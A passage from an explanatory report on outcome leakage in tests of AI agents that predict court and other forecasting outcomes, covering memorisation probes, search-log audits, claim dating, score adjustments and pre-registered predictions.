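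A model can also name the winner by guessing or by inference, for instance because insurers usually win such appeals. The evaluator can estimate how often this happens by asking the same question about unseen cases. If the model is right in a share g of unseen cases and a share a of seen ones, the share it actually remembers is roughly

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With 60% right on unseen cases and 75% on seen ones, k is 37.5%.

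Kordjamshidi and colleagues corrected for chance in a similar way in their quiz on tax problems, using a statistic called kappa. Because models tend to favour certain answer positions, the researchers also measured which positions each model favoured, then placed the right answers in positions that the model chose less often than chance. A model that tends to choose option A then gets no credit for doing so.

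A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The model may be unable to name Halloran or say who won, yet still favor the bakery because its training data included something about the ruling. Zhang and Stadie deliberately created this kind of memory by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the results and the other's left them out. The researchers estimate that even on questions with 64 such documents, the first copy's forecasts moved only about 42% of the way to the truth. A memory that weak might not surface under direct questioning, but it still improved the average Brier score by 0.063.

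The planted documents also affected answers to later, unrelated questions. Because 83% of the planted results were "no", the copy that read them gave "yes" a probability about 10 points lower on those questions. A model that has read many recent rulings for insurers might similarly underestimate the bakery's chances, and questions about Halloran would not reveal this bias.

Zhang and Stadie also tried to detect partial memory without asking the model about it. They put each question to the model in several wordings, averaged the forecasts and compared them with the results. If memory pulls forecasts only part of the way to the truth, high forecasts should be not quite high enough, and low ones not quite low enough. This pattern appeared in the copy with planted results, but only after the researchers compared the two copies and corrected for the models' overconfidence, which produces the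 opposite pattern. The method can't detect a perfectly remembered result, because that leaves no error to analyse. It also failed a stability check they had set in advance when used on commercial models, so it isn't yet ready for legal evaluations.

### Searching the agent's log

Murphy audited 2,272 search results from a set of forecasting questions. Gemini 3 Flash had screened the results during the test for information from after the reference date. For the audit, a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, checked them all again.

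| Grok's verdict | Kept by the filter | Removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No later information | 1,354 | 577 |
| Later information | 21 | 320 |

If Grok's judgments were correct, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks (93.8%), and 1.5% of the results that reached the agent contained later information. But of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web, 14 (18%) had at least one leaked result. An evaluator who reports only the rate per search result could therefore overstate how many cases are clean.

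The filter also removed a lot of legitimate evidence, since Grok found nothing wrong with 64% of what the filter discarded. But Murphy had no human-checked answers, and both models made mistakes. Gemini removed a page about typical June weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025. Grok flagged a page on the conflict in Ethiopia because it linked to an update dated three days after the limit. Murphy counts this as Grok's mistake because the page itself contained nothing new. But in a legal test, a link title can reveal the ruling, so an auditor should read link titles too.

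An auditor can safely use the real outcome, unlike a live filter, because an audit takes place after the agent has finished and can't change what the agent read. For Halloran, the auditor could search the log for the docket number, the date 14 March 2024, the word "reversed" and distinctive sentences from the opinion. The evaluator has to save each page as the agent saw it, because the live page may have changed before the audit.

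Evaluators can tell from a log that the agent saw the ruling, but not how much the ruling affected its forecast, as Murphy notes about the 14 questions. Murphy also had the agent's reasoning searched for mentions of later events, but an agent could rely on its memory of the outcome without mentioning it.

### Dating the claims behind a forecast

Zhang and colleagues estimate how much of a forecast rests on later information. Their method has four steps:

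1. Split the agent's explanation into claims, each a single statement that someone could check.
2. Sort the claims into those that are always safe, such as definitions, those that always leak, such as the result, and those that need a date check.
3. Date those claims. A language model judges whether the date given by the forecaster is plausible. If it isn't, the software searches the web for when the claim first became public. A vague date counts as the end of the period, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.
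4. Weigh every claim. The forecasting model repeats its forecast with different subsets of the claims, to find out how much each one moves it.

The weight is the claim's Shapley value, a measure that game theorists use to divide a joint gain among players. For claim i, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of claims that leaves out claim i. The number of claims is n, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is how far the forecast moves from its starting point when the model sees only the claims in S. The leaked share of the reasoning is then

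leaked share = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i leaked and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the Halloran agent gives three reasons for its forecast. A court in the same state excused late notice in 2016 (A), the trial judge ruled for Northmere (B), and the appeal court reversed that ruling in March 2024 (C). Only C leaked. The model repeats its forecast with every combination:

| Claims the model sees | Chance that the bakery wins |
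|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A | 62% |
| B | 38% |
| C | 92% |
| A and B | 50% |
| A and C | 95% |
| B and C | 89% |
| A, B and C | 92% |

The three claims can be added in six orders. C adds 42 points in the two orders where it comes first, 33 when it follows only A, 51 when it follows only B, and 42 in the two orders where it comes last, for an average of 42. The same calculation gives +7.5 for A and −7.5 for B. Using absolute values, the leaked share is 42 / (42 + 7.5 + 7.5), or 74%. With more than eight claims there are too many combinations to try, so Zhang and colleagues sample up to 1,200.

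The date check is necessary because models often give later events an earlier date. One question, set as of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Qwen3.5-35B cited a settlement with the US securities regulator and dated it to late August. The search dated the settlement to 29 September, and the leaked share was 46%.

In the same example, the software misfiled three events from August 2018, including the tweet, as timeless definitions, so it did not check their dates. The mistake did no harm because the events were early enough, but a later event misfiled the same way would have passed as safe.

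### Using claim checks to make forecasts

Zhang and colleagues also built a forecasting system, TimeSPEC, around these checks. The model searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast. A checker then dates the model's claims. If any have leaked, the model searches again and writes a new explanation, which the checker also examines. The model then makes a final forecast from the question and the claims that passed.

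The researchers compared four methods on 2,769 yes-or-no questions. The table covers the 1,942 questions that resolved before all three models' knowledge cutoffs. Each cell gives the leaked share, then a score of 100% minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2%, 80.5% | 2.7%, 86.8% | 1.0%, 83.9% |
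| Date instruction and self-check | 1.6%, 79.9% | 1.7%, 86.8% | 0.8%, 84.0% |
| Date-limited search | 13.1%, 85.4% | 8.9%, 87.8% | 4.7%, 84.2% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 83.9% | 1.0%, 87.4% | 0.8%, 83.9% |

For Qwen, TimeSPEC kept most of the improvement from search and removed most of the leaked reasoning. On the 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs, the leaked share was 2.7% to 4.2% with TimeSPEC, compared with 16.7% to 18.5% with date-limited search.

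The method partly explains these low figures. TimeSPEC's checker and the leakage measure use the same instructions for dating claims, so a leak that gets past the checker will probably get past the measure too. The model that makes the final forecast is instructed to use only the approved claims, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaked knowledge remains in its weights.

Not every drop in score under TimeSPEC comes from removing leaks. One task was to predict the basketball player Kevin Durant's 2019 contract, which paid $41.06 million a year. With only the date instruction, the model's evidence included the league's maximum salary for such a veteran, about $39.9 million, which it was allowed to use. TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million. The permitted evidence supported a much closer estimate, although Zhang and colleagues describe TimeSPEC's prediction as the honest result of using such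 evidence.

### Does leakage matter less in law?

In the legal test, one model, Qwen3.5-35B, estimated the petitioner's chance of winning in 100 US Supreme Court cases from recent terms. The petitioner is the side asking the court to overturn the decision below. The score is 1 minus the average Brier score.

| Method | Leaked share | Cases where the most influential claim leaked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
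| Date instruction only | 11.7% | 17% | 0.815 |
| Date instruction and self-check | 5.6% | 7% | 0.813 |
| Date-limited search | 32.5% | 41% | 0.835 |
| TimeSPEC | 5.9% | 5% | 0.818 |

Removing leaked claims barely changed the scores for legal prediction. In the same paper's test on share prices during the pandemic, however, a self-check lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.602. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memory adds almost nothing to legal prediction because precedents and earlier proceedings already supply enough evidence. They call enforcing the date limit "effectively free" on the legal task.

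The comparison can't support so broad a conclusion, because the model received the case name and the parties in all four versions. If it could recall a ruling from the name, it could do so in every version. The checks stop the model from citing the ruling in its explanation, but it may still base its forecast on the ruling and justify it with older precedents. There would then be no claim to flag, so the measured leaked share would be zero.

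Leaving the names in also distorts the weights, because the better the model remembers the case, the less weight a leaked claim may receive. When the software withholds claims to test their effect, its legal prompt still gives the model the case name and both parties. Suppose the name "Halloran Bakery" is enough for the model to recall the ruling. Its answer then starts at 90% instead of 50%, and the claim that the appeal court reversed the decision adds only a percentage point or two.

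The scores suggest that the model didn't recall most of the results. If it recalled a share k of them and predicted those with certainty, and had an average Brier score of b on the rest, its overall Brier score would be (1 − k) × b. With only the date instruction, the overall score was 0.185. The Supreme Court reverses more often than it affirms, so suppose petitioners won 70% of these cases. Always answering 70% would then give a Brier score of 0.21. If the model scored 0.21 on the cases it didn't recall, k would be 12%. If it scored 0.25 on them, the same as always answering 50%, k would be 26%. It could therefore have recalled a substantial minority of the rulings, or more if false memories worsened its score on other cases.

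With only 100 cases, the differences of 0.002 and 0.003 could also easily be chance. The legal test had no separate group of unseen cases for comparison, which could help show whether the model remembered the cases it was tested on. Repeating the test without names, and on cases decided after the model's training ended, would be a much better check of the researchers' conclusion.

### Comparing seen and unseen cases, with and without names

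An evaluator can run this comparison by giving the model seen and unseen cases, each once with names and once without. Search should be off, so that retrieval leakage doesn't affect the result. Suppose the model predicts the winner correctly at these rates:

| Cases | With names | Without names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Unseen | 68% | 64% | 4 points |

The model can't remember the results of unseen cases, so the fall of four points there suggests that removing names also removed useful information. If seen cases lose the same amount of information, the other six points of their fall suggest memory:

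(80 − 70) − (68 − 64) = 6 points

Evaluators need unseen cases to tell how much of a fall in scores comes from memory and how much from lost information. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* compared scores with real and invented names but had no group of unseen cases, so the small fall in scores could reflect memory, lost information or both.

Six points may also be chance. Suppose there are 200 cases in each of the four cells and the evaluator treats the cells as independent samples. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

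√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 200] = 0.064

or 6.4 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 19 points, so the data would fit no memory effect at all or a very large one.

Testing the same cases with and without names reduces this uncertainty. If each version used a separate sample of appeals, one sample might happen to contain more easy ones. In Murphy's forecasting tests, the difficulty of the question explained 62% of the variation in performance. When each case appears in both versions, its difficulty largely cancels out, and only the cases where the model's answer changes affect the estimated fall in accuracy.

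Suppose the agent gets 30 of the 200 seen cases right only with names and 10 only without, which gives the 10-point fall. Among the unseen cases, it gets 20 right only with names and 12 only without. The standard error of the six-point difference is then 4.2 points. The interval runs from about −2 to 14 points, so it still includes zero. But the evaluator would now need fewer than 400 cases in each group to distinguish a six-point effect from chance, compared with almost 900 for independent samples.

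If the model gives probabilities, the evaluator can compare the Brier scores for each case instead of counting only the answers that switch from right to wrong. This also detects cases where the model becomes less certain without changing its answer.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* compared models' results on two versions of each court document to check whether they did worse after the researcher masked the printed answers. The drop was significant in 39 of 54 combinations of model and task under McNemar's test, which uses only the documents where the two versions gave different results. That test assesses one drop at a time. To test whether the drop is larger on seen cases than on unseen ones, the evaluator can repeatedly resample whole cases, keeping both versions of each together, and recalculate the difference between the two drops each time.

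Even a precise six-point estimate would have two weaknesses. It may be too low, because if the model recognises Halloran from the rooftop tank, its memory helps in both versions and the fall between them misses that help. It may also be too high, because names can trigger legitimate knowledge. A model may know more about companies in older cases, such as an insurer's reputation for fighting late claims, and lose more when the evaluator removes their names. Some of the six points would then come from lost information rather than memory of the outcome. Matching the two groups by court, type of dispute and prominence of the parties reduces this second problem.

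### Adjusting a score for leakage

The difference between seen and unseen cases, 80% against 68%, may not all come from memory. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have learned the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by 0.044 to 0.061 on a scale based on the Brier score. Models have a legitimate advantage on events close to their training, and this recency effect produces the same pattern as memory.

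Zhang and Stadie prove that more test questions can't solve this. If an agent's Brier score on seen cases is 0.14, its honest score could in principle be anything from 0.14 to 1, because the test never reveals what it would have scored without memory. The evaluator needs some outside reference, such as a model that can't know the results of any of the cases but whose knowledge ages in a similar way. The estimated inflation B is

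B = (change in the tested model's error) − (change in the clean model's error)

where each change runs from seen to unseen cases, after matching the mix of cases. The adjusted scores are then

adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + B

adjusted accuracy = measured accuracy − B

Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.14 on seen cases and 0.20 on unseen ones, while the clean model has 0.19 and 0.21 on the same two groups. The tested model's error rises by 0.06 and the clean model's by 0.02, so B is 0.04 and the adjusted score is 0.18.

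The choice of clean model strongly affects the estimate of inflation. A weak model may contain so little information about recent events that its score hardly changes with time, which makes the tested model look more contaminated. Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation for a Qwen3.5 model when they compared it with GPT-5, whose performance over time was the closest match. The estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

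An evaluator without a suitable clean model can look for a sudden jump in performance at the knowledge cutoff. General knowledge should go out of date gradually, whereas direct memory of results should stop at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They compared its forecasts with those that earlier GPT models had made before the results were known, and its advantage was 0.078 greater just before the cutoff than just after it. But there were only 60 questions before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a jump of 0.034, which could be due to chance. They found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4, but they could reliably detect only jumps of at least about 0.08 to 0.11.

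A jump at the cutoff measures leakage only around that date, so the evaluator shouldn't use it to correct the score for a whole test. The jump can also be larger than the benefit from leakage. In the models with planted results, the jump was 0.052, but the average improvement on the planted questions was 0.024. Part of the difference arose because the planted "no" results made the model worse on later questions, which made the jump larger.

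No one seems to have calculated an adjusted score for a legal test. Zhang and Stadie used public forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of each question. Most appeals have no such forecasts, so a legal evaluator might have to use past reversal rates for the same court and type of case. The jump at the cutoff may also understate leakage in law, because a model may remember older rulings better than those issued just before its training ended.

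## Does testing only on newly decided cases solve the problem?

Testing only on newly decided cases prevents a model from recalling the result from its training, but the result can still leak in other ways. The ruling soon appears on the web, and the case file may still come from the judgment. Leading models are also now so recent that few decisions are newer than all of them. A November 2026 audit of cancer-trial forecasts found that models scored much lower on trials that ended after their training, and showed how splitting a test by the wrong date can hide what models remember. The cleanest test is to record each prediction before the court rules, which can mean waiting months for the answer.

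### Newer than every model in the comparison

Suppose the appeal court had decided Halloran on 10 June 2026 instead of in March 2024. If a model's training data ended in April 2026, it couldn't include the opinion, a newsletter about it or a later case that cites it. The data might still cover the flood and the trial ruling, which the model is allowed to use. The evaluator wouldn't need to remove the parties' names to keep the model from recalling the outcome, so the agent could have all the details of the dispute.

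A second model with data up to the end of June could have read the opinion. A comparison on this case would favor that model, so a fair test needs rulings newer than the training data of every model tested. Each time the evaluator adds a newer model, they have to remove some of the old cases and rescore the earlier models on those that remain.

### Why a stated cutoff is no guarantee

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that later information may be missing or wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers don't offer it as a way to separate test questions the model has seen from those it hasn't. The date may cover only the main stage of training, and material from later stages, such as people's ratings of the model's answers, can contain newer information.

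Paleka and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, and it answered that it had no information about such a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Officials had not announced that date until 8 November. The researchers can't confirm that this was a leak, because the press had already discussed a November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day. But an evaluator who had asked only the first question would have concluded that the model had no information about the meeting.

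A model can also receive later information from its system prompt, the instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Willison (2026) quotes the prompt for Claude Opus 5, whose training data end in May 2026. The prompt notes that US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two other models on 12 June, and that Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A similar note about a major court ruling would reveal the result to the model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using the developer interface and writing their own system prompt.

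The release date is a safer limit than the cutoff, because a model whose weights stay fixed can't learn anything after its release. Paleka and colleagues suggest either using that date or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The evaluator also has to check which model answered. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) requested Gemini 3.5 Flash but got answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash, because Google had started supplying the newer model under the old name.

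### How few decisions are left

The number of usable cases depends heavily on whether they are counted from a model's cutoff or its release date. The table gives both dates for six leading models. The first three cutoffs come from the developers (Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). For Claude Opus 5.5, Fezzi gives the cutoff and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives the release date. The cutoffs of the two newest models come from a software directory (TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026)). Where a source gives only the month of a cutoff, the count starts at the end of that month.

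| Model | Stated cutoff | Released in 2026 | Days from cutoff to 5 December 2026 | Days from release to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July | 188 | 134 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September | 158 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September | 219 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 22 September | 158 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November | 158 | 26 |
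| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November | 201 | 18 |

A comparison of all six could use about five months of rulings if the evaluator trusts the cutoffs, but only 18 days if the evaluator uses the release dates.

The US Supreme Court is a particularly poor source of new cases at this time of year. It hears argument in roughly 60 cases a term, starting in October, and usually decides the last of them by early July. Training data that runs to the end of June 2026 could cover most of last term's rulings, and most of this term's won't come until 2027.

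Even a full term is a small sample. If an agent predicts 70% of 60 decisions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 60) = 0.70 ± 0.12

so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 82%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 323 decisions, or more than five terms.

A score of 70% would also be unimpressive. The Supreme Court has ruled for the petitioner in roughly 70% of argued cases in recent terms, so a program that always predicted a win for the petitioner would do as well. If a better agent departed from that rule in 14 of the 60 cases and was right in 10 of them, its accuracy would be 80% rather than 70%. But coin tosses would get at least 10 of those 14 cases right about 9% of the time, so the improvement could still be luck.

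The sample is effectively smaller still if several appeals depend on the same legal question. Paleka and colleagues describe this problem for forecasts that all depend on one election. A forecaster who treats one result as certain will do very badly or very well, and in a contest between many models, a model that guessed right may come first. If ten pending appeals depend on the same clause of a statute, an agent could get all ten right or all ten wrong on a single guess.

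Lower courts decide far more cases, so an evaluator can collect a large sample much sooner. But US federal appeals courts affirm most of the decisions they review, so an agent that always names the usual winner would score even higher there.

### A warning from cancer trials

Fezzi's audit shows what can go wrong when an evaluator relies on dates. Four models forecast whether each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials (large, late-stage tests of a treatment) would finish or stop early. About three-quarters finished. The score was the AUC, the chance that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen completed trial as more likely to finish than a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

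The first problem was input leakage. Once a trial has stopped, the enrolment figure in the public trial registry is the number of patients who had joined by then, although it looks like part of the trial's design. Fezzi used old versions of the records to recover the planned numbers. Stopped trials had typically enrolled 47% of their target, compared with 102% for completed ones. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone had an AUC of 0.755, while planned enrolment, which was known at the start, had an AUC of 0.455.

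A legal database could leak the outcome in the same way. The total number of filings in the Halloran appeal could hint at how the case ended, even if it looks like a neutral detail, because a dispute that settles early will have fewer filings. Comparing today's record with an earlier version would reveal the problem, if the court keeps earlier versions.

The models also recognised the trials. Fezzi removed the title, the identifier and the enrolment figure and asked which trial the remaining details described. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit registry number, which nobody could guess from the design, for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was uninformative, because each said yes for between 89% and 99% of the trials.

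In another version, the models received only the trial's identifier and title. Their scores were within 0.016 of their scores with the full record without enrolment, so the design details added almost nothing once the trial was identified.

Fezzi then tested the models on 136 other trials whose registry status became final on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff. For comparison, the table includes a simple statistical model trained only on trials that had started by 2015. Neither test included enrolment.

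| Forecaster | 675 older trials | 136 newer trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |
| Statistical model | 0.556 | 0.566 |

The language models may have done worse on the newer trials because they could no longer rely on memory, or because those trials were harder to predict. The statistical model did about equally well on both sets, but its results were so close to guessing that they provide little evidence about whether the newer trials were harder.

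### How a split by date misled

Fezzi shows that a simpler check, which an evaluator might have tried before looking at those newer trials, is misleading. The check divides the 675 trials by when their results appeared in the registry (up to 2022, in 2023 and 2024, or from 2025 onwards) and compares the scores. Every forecaster's score fell from the oldest group to the newest, but the statistical model's fell most, from 0.789 to 0.550. Since that model can't remember any trial, its drop would suggest that the newest trials were harder for everyone and that the language models weren't using memory.

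The check fails for two reasons:

- **The newest trials were not unseen.** Researchers often post results about a year after a trial ends. All 675 trials had finished collecting data for their main result by 16 December 2025, well before Claude's June 2026 cutoff, and Claude could name 66% of the newest group.
- **The enrolment leak had changed.** In the oldest group, stopped trials had enrolled far fewer patients than completed ones, so enrolment gave away the outcome. The stopped trials in the newest group had run longer and enrolled more patients. The statistical model's score fell because it had lost its main clue.

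A legal evaluator could make the first mistake by sorting cases according to the date a database added them. If a court announced a ruling in 2025 and the database added the opinion in September 2026, a model trained up to June 2026 could know who won. As with the reference date, the relevant date is when the result first became public.

Fezzi also compared models with different cutoffs. Claude could have seen the results of 93 of the 136 newer trials, and GPT-5.5 could have seen none. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been largest on those 93. It was only 0.010 there, compared with 0.237 on the 43 trials that neither model could have seen. Fezzi takes this as evidence that memory doesn't explain the lead. But only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early, so part of the large lead on them is probably chance. The comparison also can't rule out that the models remembered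 some results.

### What can still go wrong with new cases

An agent can still find a new ruling through search as soon as the court publishes it, and date filters miss many pages that reveal results. Vals AI avoids this problem in its test on recent Canadian decisions by supplying the documents, but an agent that researches the law on the open web needs the same protection for a new case as for an old one.

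The agent can also find other people's predictions. While an appeal is pending, law professors write about it, journalists report how the judges seemed to lean at oral argument, and people may bet on the result. This isn't outcome leakage, because it was all public before the ruling. But Paleka and colleagues warn that comparing a model with human forecasters becomes circular if the model can copy them. They suggest giving the model the human forecasts and measuring how much it improves on them. In Halloran, if commentators gave the bakery a 65% chance of winning and the agent's estimate is 66%, the agent has added very little, even if the bakery wins.

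Waiting for cases to end also affects which ones enter the test. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark, and at least 10% in another, were there only because the event had happened early. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could be included before then only if the answer was yes.

In law, the cases that finish early are also easier. Lera and colleagues found that US civil cases that would last longer were already harder to predict at their first filing. An evaluator who takes only lawsuits filed since July 2026 that have already ended would get many that one side barely contested. Agents would do better on these than on typical disputes, even if no outcomes leaked.

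One remedy is to list every case pending on a chosen date and wait until all of them end. Under a similar rule from Paleka and colleagues, evaluators use a question only if they could check every possible answer by now. A full Supreme Court term comes close to meeting this rule, because the court decides nearly all the cases it hears by the summer. A test on only the rulings issued by January would not meet it, and could miss the most divisive cases, which often come last.

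### How accurate can an honest forecast be?

An evaluator who knew how predictable court cases are could recognize an implausibly high score. Lera and colleagues provide the best available estimate for ordinary lawsuits. Their statistical model was right 61% of the time overall, but its accuracy varied widely with its confidence. When it gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it was equally confident of a loss, it was right 95% of the time. It was that confident for only about one filing in twenty. Forecasts in the middle of the probability range were right about half the time.

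More information improved accuracy only slightly. A version that used only basic facts, such as the court, the area of law and the type of party, was right 58% of the time. Adding the text of the filings, the results of similar cases, and the records of judges and law firms raised this to 61%. Almost all the improvement came in cases that were already fairly clear. In the hardest cases, the extra information made no difference, and later filings didn't make the result any easier to predict.

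An agent that hasn't seen the rulings should therefore do much better on some disputes than on others. In this study, injury and other tort claims were the most predictable, while business, property and intellectual-property disputes were the least. A leaked result helps with any kind of case, so if an agent is right 90% of the time on both injury claims and business disputes, the evaluator should search its log for the rulings before attributing its accuracy to legal reasoning.

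Forecasts could do better than 61%, though. Lera and colleagues call the figure a lower bound, because better information could improve the forecasts and a strong language model might get more from the same documents than their statistical model did. Their model also had to choose between three outcomes, including settlement, whereas the Halloran agent chooses between two. Some settlements appear in court records only as dismissals, which the study counted as losses for the plaintiff, so some forecasts counted as wrong may have been right.

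### Predictions made before the ruling

The most reliable method is to collect the agent's prediction while the case is still pending. In Halloran, the evaluator would have run the agent on 1 March 2024, stored its answer and waited for 14 March. The agent could have used the live web and the parties' real names, because there was no ruling to find or remember. The evaluator also couldn't have drawn the case file from the court's opinion, because it didn't exist yet.

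The prediction has to stay unchanged until the ruling. To show that it has, the evaluator can publish the prediction in advance or, to keep it private, publish a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone altered the file, the code would no longer match. The evaluator should also publish the full list of cases in advance, because otherwise a developer could make many predictions and reveal only the successful ones. The list needs a rule for appeals that settle and for results that leak before the ruling, as happened in Dobbs.

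Legal scholars tested predictions on undecided cases long before language models existed. In the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, Theodore Ruger and colleagues collected predictions for cases in the court's 2002 term before oral argument. A statistical model that used a few general features of each case predicted 75% of the results correctly, while legal experts got 59% right. In a typical term, predicting that the petitioner will win every case would be right more than 59% of the time.

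The examples for current legal AI are much smaller. National Law Review's test of three platforms covered only one pending case, which is far too few to estimate the platforms' accuracy.

The main drawback is the wait for decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2 after 69 days (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An evaluator who collects predictions from today's models for the current Supreme Court term will probably not have all the decisions until about July 2027, and by then both companies are likely to have replaced those models.
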